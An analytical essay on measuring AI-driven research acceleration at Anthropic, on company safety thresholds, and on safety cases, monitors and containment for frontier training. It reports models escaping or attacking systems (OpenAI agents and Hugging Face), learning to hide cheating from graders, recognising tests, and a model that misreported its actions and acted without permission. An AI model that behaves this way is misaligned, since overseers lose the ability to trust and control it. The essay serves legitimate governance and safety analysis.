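Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. By the company's count, the share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. This measure is more relevant than a count of code to Ball's question of whether people still direct the research. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the ratings depend on a judgment about what counts as leading a piece of work.

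The share of work AI does also doesn't measure how much it speeds up the whole. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only a third faster. The forecaster Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. He was projecting more than a year ahead from a short record, and the last tasks may be much harder to hand over to AI than the first.

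### Capability scores over time

Another approach is to measure how quickly models improve. This captures what matters most for safety, but it includes every cause of progress, so analysts must work out how much of the progress came from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. A new way of training models can therefore nearly double the rate of progress, whether or not AI is doing much of the research.

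The result also depends on which tests go into the score. Epoch AI compared four measures of progress and found an acceleration in three of them around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, an index built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration.

Capability scores also lack a natural unit like the metre. A rise from 140 to 150 may not represent the same gain in ability as a rise from 150 to 160, so an apparent acceleration can partly reflect how analysts built the scale. Perplexity, which OpenAI suggests as a common yardstick, is more clearly defined but does not capture improvements that come after pretraining, such as reasoning. For that reason, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* based its questions on the judgment of an imaginary panel of experts instead. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving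 rapidly* that the capabilities of the public models METR tests are also becoming harder to measure.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November, combined several of these measures, with far more access than outsiders usually get. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, and figures for headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also saw internal surveys and held about 15 interviews with key staff. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic refused a few requests for data, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before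 the report was made public.

METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Data from new unreleased models affected this result. Before METR added that data, the published estimate was 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These newer models make a lasting change in Anthropic's rate of progress more plausible. Based on public models alone,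 someone could argue that Anthropic made one large jump, with Claude Mythos, and then returned to its old rate.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 does not cover all of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it allows for errors in each model's score, but not for the choice of models. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, which affects how large a gain each new success represents. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

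Press accounts give different ranges for METR's overall conclusion, including 1.5 to 2.5 and 1.3 to 3. The second matches METR's statement, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. This is the judgment of a team that did not fully agree, based on everything it saw, and is separate from the statistical interval for the test scores. Both ranges extend well above and below 2, so if a law had imposed duties at a twofold acceleration, METR's measurement would not have been enough to tell with any confidence whether Anthropic had reached it.

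#### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute was already growing and contributing to the earlier trend, so it could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster. METR was able to check this against Anthropic's figures for training compute in each area of development, but its summary gives only the conclusion.

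METR is less certain how much AI contributed. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, about 80% by its subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. AI would then have sped up research by a factor of 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7.

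The interviews suggest that AI could have this effect by making experiments quicker to program. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Staff said AI contributed more by assisting them than by working fully autonomously, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon contribute more.

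In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging service, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive in October. That was twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. They voted with emoji, and METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. Greenblatt's formula shows how much smaller the effect on the whole company would be, if its computing power stayed fixed:

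| Rise in researchers' output | Where the figure comes from | Implied research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Kwa's central estimate, from code output | 1.7 |
| 4 times | Anthropic staff, March 2026 | 2.1 |
| 12 times | Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 3.9 |

The October polls imply a speed-up above the top of METR's range. Staff may have overestimated their gains or done many extra tasks of little value, or a shortage of computing power may hold research back more than the formula accounts for.

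METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This finding is directly relevant to the brakes in the growth model, but METR is not confident in it because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

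METR says its estimate may be too high because the index relies on tasks with answers that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. METR says the estimate may also be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again, and because the index has at times understated how much more useful the models became in practice.

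#### Objections to the assessment

Ball objects in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that computing power matters for inference (running finished models) as well as for training. Anthropic uses its finished models to write code, design experiments, produce training data and analyse results. Every frontier developer has increased its inference computing enormously since METR's baseline period.

This does not contradict METR's view that AI caused most of the acceleration, because a company that runs more copies of a model is buying more AI labour. But if the acceleration came mainly from better models, each improvement could help produce the next, whereas if it came mainly from running more copies, it would last only as long as Anthropic could keep increasing its spending on chips. METR saw Anthropic's spending figures for running agents, but readers cannot use them to judge between these explanations.

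They also have to trust METR on much else, more than METR considers ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026).

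An earlier disagreement shows why outside access matters. Anthropic's public risk report in August described its research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. People without access had less evidence. Greenblatt, who has studied the question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

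### Metrics that developers could report

Chan and colleagues propose that developers regularly track a set of metrics, because no single one measures automation reliably and each can make up for some of the others' weaknesses. They are concerned with the "oversight gap" as well as speed. This gap is the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it receives. It could grow if AI produced more work than people could review, or shrink if AI made fewer errors than people and helped find those that remained.

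Their recommendations for companies cover three questions:

| Question | Easier to collect | Harder to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI speeding up safety research as much as work on capabilities? | Tests of AI on research tasks; staff surveys | Controlled trials comparing people and AI |
| How is automation affecting oversight? | Use of AI in high-stakes decisions; how researchers spend their time; lists of what AI systems have permission to do | Incidents in which AI subverts the research; later reviews of how well oversight worked |
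| How much research has AI taken over? | Number of researchers; how the company divides its computing power; share of research spending that goes to capital | How researchers spend their time |

The share of spending on capital is a useful metric because a developer that replaces researchers with AI will shift its budget from salaries to chips. Some metrics are more informative together. For example, if a company used AI for more of its high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in AI's work, that would be a stronger warning than either change alone.

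Publishing two of these metrics would also have helped outsiders judge METR's assessment. The number of researchers would have given them some idea of how much hiring contributed to the acceleration, and a breakdown of computing power would have helped them evaluate Ball's objection about inference. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent groups begin estimating both from public sources.

For more sensitive information, they recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly of industry-wide totals only. They consider four metrics good candidates: the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents of subversion, the division of computing power and the share of spending that goes to capital. Industry totals would protect trade secrets, but a threshold scheme applied to individual developers would need each developer's figures, even if only the regulator saw them.

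## Where companies draw the line, and how the line moves

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each include capability thresholds for AI research in their voluntary safety frameworks. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had reached its own threshold. The episode is an unusually good test of how such a threshold works, because METR had just spent 11 weeks examining the company's data.

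### What the frameworks require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated research. One is to have models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI progress, which has three conditions:

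- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
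- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years of progress in one. Suppose a developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a combined 9-fold gain. At double the rate, it would make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic adds that doubling its researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

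OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has High and Critical levels for each kind of risk, including AI self-improvement. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels". The table gives the levels for AI research as worded in September 2025, before Google merged them with its section on misaligned AI in April 2026.

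| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Twice the rate of progress, with AI plausibly a substantial cause | Critical: a gain as large as that between the models o1 and o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, repeatedly over several months | AI has made progress substantially faster than historical rates |
| Automation | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers | High: as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer. Critical: an agent better than human research scientists | Models could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
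| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |
| What follows | Planned work on security, monitoring and alignment, and in some cases outside review | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | A safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) before general release |

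Under these definitions, the same company could cross one threshold and not another. If AI doubled the speed of its research, it could be over Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's fivefold mark, while Google would have to decide what "substantially" means. The companies also require safety checks at different points. Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety cases to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach its advanced levels for AI research, so the check comes before a model could start work on its successor.

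Insiders make the decision at all three companies. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April update, welcomed several of its changes but found that Google still relied on internal judgment with little outside accountability. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* pointed out that the company's safety document for GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. It also objected that OpenAI had never defined the safeguards that would satisfy its Critical standard.

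### The end of the unconditional pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to pausing development at its thresholds if it could not put the required safeguards in place, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February rewrite of its policy dropped that commitment.

Anthropic reasoned that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

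The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. At the threshold for automated research, the company plans to do the following:

- fund ambitious projects to protect its systems against the best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including misconduct by staff or by AI systems
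- assess its models systematically for misalignment
- become better at finding weaknesses in its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- publish its progress, subject to outside review.

The industry recommendations are stricter. Under them, a developer should make a strong argument that its models do not have dangerous goals, and that neither a leading state nor the developer's own chief executive could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following [these recommendations] unilaterally".

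Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor at this level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. In a close race against a careless rival, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

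Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's revised framework allowed OpenAI to release a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

Holden Karnofsky, who argued for Anthropic's rewrite of its scaling policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", which leaves outsiders to rely on trust. The two disagree about whether the change was justified, but both describe a policy under which reaching the threshold no longer stops development by itself.

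### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, automating research was very low. METR reviewed the argument and concluded in May that the report did not adequately support it. METR objected to flaws in the staff survey and said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

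ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction, because its models scored so close to the maximum on its best tests of individual research tasks that the tests could no longer measure further improvement. Anthropic could no longer support the rating by citing tasks its models failed, so the rating depended more on whether the overall rate of progress had doubled.

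Anthropic said publicly that it had not crossed the threshold, although its private estimate was just below 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by 15 July, but *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, which meant describing its risks to investors. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus:

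- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

The last version also dropped a sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Yet a day earlier, in the document accompanying its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's expected rate of progress.

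That distinction affects when Anthropic must get outside review. The policy requires it when a risk report has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold. But the threshold is a doubling in a company's rate of progress, and several models may contribute to that. A determination based on future models therefore leaves it unclear when the duty begins.

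In the November filing, Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" but did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or what it would do differently. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. According to ETV Bharat, the analysis Sam McCandlish promised on 5 November was to follow within weeks and cover where Anthropic stood against the policy.

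Anthropic had completed at least one of its planned measures before the announcement. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on 6 October the company finished building an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological weapons. The Straits Times reported that on 30 November Amodei announced the 14-day waiting period and the delay to the next model's pretraining, and said Anthropic would extend the delay if its safety work had not progressed enough by January. The policy does not call for a waiting period at this threshold, and it requires a delay only if the conditions about competitors are met.

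### An estimate on both sides of the threshold

METR's published estimate is 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be above Anthropic's threshold of 2. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of that is roughly 40%.

A rule therefore has to specify which part of the range must reach 2 before the duties begin. Anthropic had crossed the threshold if the upper bound counts, was just short of it if the central estimate counts, and was far short if the lower bound counts. With errors of the same relative size, a rule based on the upper bound would take effect at a central estimate of about 1.4, and one based on the lower bound at about 2.5.

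Toby Ord disputes the central estimate. He argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, which would normally produce a one-off jump in ability. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that, after allowing for this, he gets an acceleration of only about 1.4. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had not redacted, and not the main reason for METR's conclusion. Outsiders can't settle this without the redacted evidence.

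Anthropic's current policy doesn't specify how confident the company must be that a doubling has occurred. It depends only on whether Anthropic has determined that it met the threshold. The 2024 version was stricter about uncertainty. It required an affirmative case that Anthropic's models were "sufficiently far" from each threshold. This worked like an upper-bound rule, because a company unsure which side of a threshold it was on could not make that case. An estimate just below 2 would have had trouble passing.

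For hacking capabilities, OpenAI used something closer to the older approach. In August 2026 it concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model, Astra, and announced this without waiting for proof. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites this preliminary evidence as one reason to strengthen the company's safeguards throughout training.

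An upper-bound rule sometimes slows a company that is still below the threshold, while a lower-bound rule lets some companies go well past it before they have to act. The second error is worse if losing control would be irreversible. An upper-bound rule also gives developers a reason to measure well, because better data could narrow the range and show that they are safely below the threshold. Under a lower-bound rule, poor data helps developers because a wider range lets them go further before they have to act. If the range widened to METR's broader judgment of 1.3 to 3 around an estimate of 2, the estimate would have to reach about 3.1 before the lower bound crossed the threshold.

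The words "observe or expect" also matter because measurements arrive late. By the time test scores show a faster trend, the research behind it is already done. Acting on a forecast avoids that delay, but a forecast is harder to check. METR reported that Anthropic's redactions had removed forecasts for future models, so readers of the November filing could not examine the kind of evidence its determination rested on.

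### How much of the acceleration AI must cause

Even a perfect measurement of the speed of progress would not settle whether Anthropic had met its policy's threshold, because the threshold also depends on what would have happened without AI. In the examples below, the fastest earlier rate of progress is 1.

| Example | Rate without AI | Actual rate | Actual rate ÷ rate without AI | Actual rate ÷ fastest earlier rate |
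|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes the whole acceleration | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| AI causes 80% of it, as METR estimates | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| AI makes up for a slowdown elsewhere | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Read literally, the policy requires both of the last two columns to reach 2, so only the first example qualifies. On METR's central figures for October, Anthropic would still have needed to progress at 2.4 times its earlier rate to meet the threshold. But thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read its report and the policy together and thought Anthropic had already met the threshold. Someone who gives more weight to the second condition would agree with her, since 80% is surely a substantial part of a doubling.

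This disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted METR's figure of 80%. If AI had caused only half of the acceleration, the rate without AI would have been 1.5, and AI would have sped up research by a third. A company near the threshold could therefore stay below it by crediting more of its progress to hiring or larger computers, and outsiders would find it hard to prove the company wrong.

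Anthropic's July revision addresses the last example in the table. Staff had asked whether the threshold would count as met if AI made progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall rate was constant or falling. Anthropic decided that it would not, because other factors might continue to offset AI's contribution and no further acceleration would follow. This makes sense if the threshold is meant to detect an explosive feedback loop. But AI would be doing just as much of the research as if progress were accelerating, and people might understand just as little of it. A threshold based on speed would miss that danger, so a law concerned with human oversight would need another threshold.

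### Developers judging themselves

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the resulting development plans. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body with no financial stake in the company, must also approve a report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with those from other developers. Otherwise, the board and the Trust learn of the decision after the executives make it.

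The trigger for mandatory outside review has the same weakness. Review becomes mandatory only once Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, so a company that wrongly believed its model was below the threshold would not have to let an outsider check. The Trust can request a review at any time, but it had not requested one for the August report when thezvi examined that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR was able to show that the public report understated the acceleration, but only because Anthropic had invited it in and given it the private version.

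OpenAI faced a similar dispute in July, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked. The threshold could also be read as requiring a model to find a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gave it deep control of a computer's operating system. Only OpenAI, which wrote the threshold, could decide which reading applied.

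A company does not always judge in its own favour. In the month it listed its shares, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, even though the news could have led to demands that it slow down. It also had reasons to disclose this, since misleading investors can bring legal penalties and some investors may have welcomed evidence of rapid progress. Breaking a voluntary policy, by contrast, usually damages only a company's reputation. Anthropic first reported the determination in the document with legal force, which suggests that requiring companies to report to a regulator could reveal information that a voluntary framework does not.

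### When the company can redraw the line

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company publishes each new version with a list of the changes, but it doesn't need consent from anyone outside. It changed the definition of its threshold for AI research twice in 2026, in April and July. The July revision took effect a week before the date by which METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed the threshold. There is no evidence that Anthropic timed it for that reason, and the revision concerned a case that did not apply to Anthropic because its progress was speeding up. But a company that can redefine its own threshold could exempt itself just as its measurements approached that threshold.

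Anthropic has also abandoned earlier promises about thresholds. In 2023 it said it would define the next level of danger, including early-warning tests, before training a model that reached the current one. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards without having published those tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

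Defenders of the revisions can reply that the first thresholds were guesses about systems that did not yet exist, and that correcting them is a form of learning. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. The company later concluded that this ability did not justify those safeguards at the level it had first chosen, and decided that reaching that level should prompt further tests instead. Keeping the original rule would have directed effort at the wrong problem. Anthropic admits that the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning that it is hard to define in a way the company can measure.

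One change may have made the threshold easier to reach. The 2025 policy defined dramatic acceleration by comparison with progress from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic estimated that effective computing power, which combines more computing with better algorithms, grew about 35-fold a year in that period. Fitting two years of that growth into one would mean an increase of about a thousandfold, whereas the example in the current policy requires an 81-fold increase. If that example is close to Anthropic's real baseline, the bar for declaring an acceleration is now much lower. The April revision also clarified the earlier wording, which Anthropic acknowledged could be read as a doubling of researchers' productivity.

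New evidence is a good reason to let thresholds change, but a weaker reason to let the company they bind decide when and how. A regulator would also have to revise its thresholds, but it could require notice and reasons for each change, and could stop a developer from changing a definition during an assessment. Even under a voluntary policy, Anthropic could make its revisions easier to judge by reporting, for some time after each change, whether it would have crossed the threshold as previously worded.

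## What a safety bar would have to prove

Even if everyone agrees that a company such as Anthropic has crossed a capability threshold, a regulator can't decide consistently whether to approve its next step until someone defines the safety bar the company must meet.

### Amodei's fifth principle

Amodei's fifth principle would let the government block the training or deployment of a model past a capability threshold unless safety and security had improved to match. A hostile but detailed summary, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), adds that one agency would set both the thresholds and the corresponding safety and security requirements. Amodei suggests the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, for this role.

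Under the fifth principle, the agency could block a model that lacked the required safeguards even if the model posed no imminent danger. The industry draft that Anthropic backed in October would have restricted this power except in cases of imminent catastrophic harm, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The fifth principle also goes further than Amodei's second, under which someone has to find that a model poses an unacceptable risk before the government can block it.

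Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" but never zero. This implies that some risk is tolerable, though he gives no figure. The evidence required for training would also have to differ from the evidence required for deployment, because a developer can test a new model before deploying it but not before training it.

OpenAI is more specific about the first bar, which it wants to base on monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Anews reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called on 22 November for developers to agree on the improvements in monitoring they would need before crossing each threshold. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot verify the company's perplexity scores, which come from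 its internal code. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reported that in September OpenAI called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". These standards would not automatically require licences or official approval, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, so a company could fail to meet them and still go ahead.

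### Three ways to write a bar

A regulator could write the bar as a list of required practices, as a maximum level of risk, or as a demand for a safety case. The table shows how each might apply to AI agents that could escape from a test environment.

| Form of bar | Possible rule | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| Required practices | Run a monitor on every agent and keep records that nobody can alter | Whether the monitor and the records exist and work |
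| Maximum risk | No more than one undetected escape in ten million runs | Whether the evidence supports that figure |
| Safety case | Show why escapes will not lead to serious harm | Whether the whole argument holds, including its assumptions |

Required practices are the easiest to enforce. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, want policymakers to oversee the writing of science-based protocols for AI research. They point out that the summer's attacks came from models that companies were still developing and testing. But OpenAI could have followed a rule requiring isolated test environments and still had the Hugging Face accident. Lists of required practices also encourage companies to comply only on paper. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's AI law and kept a separate policy of its own.

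A maximum level of risk is closer to what the public cares about. For large airliners, regulators in the United States and Europe require that a catastrophic system failure occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The US nuclear regulator uses a guideline of one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation. Nobody could test an airliner for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts and the number of backups. They can do this because they understand how the parts fail and have decades of accident records. AI developers have neither, and their frameworks describe the tolerated risk in words. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's 2025 policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025), described reducing risks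 from misaligned models "to acceptable levels".

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people. They suit a young technology because each developer can use different methods to support the same conclusion, and OpenAI wants shared standards to allow that. But *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The people who write a safety case usually want to go ahead, and a reviewer may find it hard to notice a danger they left out.

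These forms can be combined. A safety case could conclude that risk stays below a set maximum and cite a list of practices as part of its evidence. The regulator would then know what the practices were meant to achieve, and could require more if they fell short.

### OpenAI's safety case for training

At the end of September 2026, shortly after pausing work on its most capable models, OpenAI published "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and public deployment. OpenAI groups its recommendations under alignment training, containment and monitoring. The table pairs these with the claims such practices would have to support and the evidence a reviewer would need.

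| Claim | OpenAI's recommended practices | Evidence a reviewer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not teach the model to misbehave | Clean up the training tasks, penalise cheating and track whether the model recognises tests | How often graders still reward cheating, and how the model behaves when it sees no sign of a test |
| A misbehaving model cannot escape | Use saved versions of models in training to attack the test environments and the services they can reach | Failed escape attempts by models at least as capable as the one in training |
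| The developer will notice an attempt and stop it | Monitor agents live, keep tamper-proof records and alert a person on call | The share of real attempts that the monitor catches, and how quickly the run stops |

OpenAI also advises developers not to show a model's step-by-step reasoning to automated graders. If a grader penalized the model for writing that it planned to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without writing down its plan.

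Under these guidelines, a live monitor would automatically pause a training run if it detected dangerous behaviour, before the model caused harm. A developer would also set a limit on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and exceeding that limit would block further progress.

Choosing the monitor's sensitivity is difficult. Suppose a run includes a million tasks, and the model tries to escape in 10 of them. A monitor that catches 99% of real attempts but also flags 0.1% of harmless tasks would probably catch all 10, but it would also raise about 1,000 false alarms. Training would hardly advance if every alarm paused the run, but staff who dismissed alarms quickly to keep it going could easily dismiss a real one.

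OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal deployment, or from there to outside users. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. OpenAI relies heavily on containment at this stage because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Its safety argument for training therefore depends much more on what the model can reach than on what it would try to do.

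That argument weakens once a model helps build its successor. A model that does research needs access to the company's code, computers and experiments, so the developer has to remove some of the barriers that made training safe. OpenAI acknowledges that alignment matters more as models gain access. A developer therefore cannot reuse its safety case for training unchanged in a safety check before internal deployment.

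OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models develop complex new behaviour at each level of capability. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi was unsure the full plan would be enough but thought it would be far better than existing practice.

The same article describes a case where poor test results did stop a release. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. The model also pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Both findings were comparisons with the previous model, so they would not have revealed a problem that the two models shared. Altman treated the decision as routine because the model would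 not have been good for users. A safety bar would be harder to uphold if customers wanted a model that had failed it.

### How much a clean test record proves

A safety case is likely to include many tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose evaluators give a model 3,000 independent chances to disable its monitor, and it never does. If the model has probability p of disabling the monitor each time, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so the evaluators can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. More generally, n independent tests without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate.

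A model that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. The model might never fail, but 3,000 tests cannot show that. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million, evaluators would need 3 million tests without a failure. If they find a failure and the developer retrains the model to correct it, they have to start again, because the earlier tests were of a different model.

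Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on the harm. A company might accept 1,000 badly written programs in a million but not 1,000 attempts to disable a monitor. It can reduce the danger by adding more safeguards, as OpenAI does. If three safeguards each miss 1% of attempts and their errors are unrelated, all three will miss the same attempt about once in a million. But if all three are AI monitors with a shared blind spot that covers 0.5% of attempts, all three will miss at least 5,000 in a million. A safety case therefore needs evidence that each safeguard works and that their errors are unrelated.

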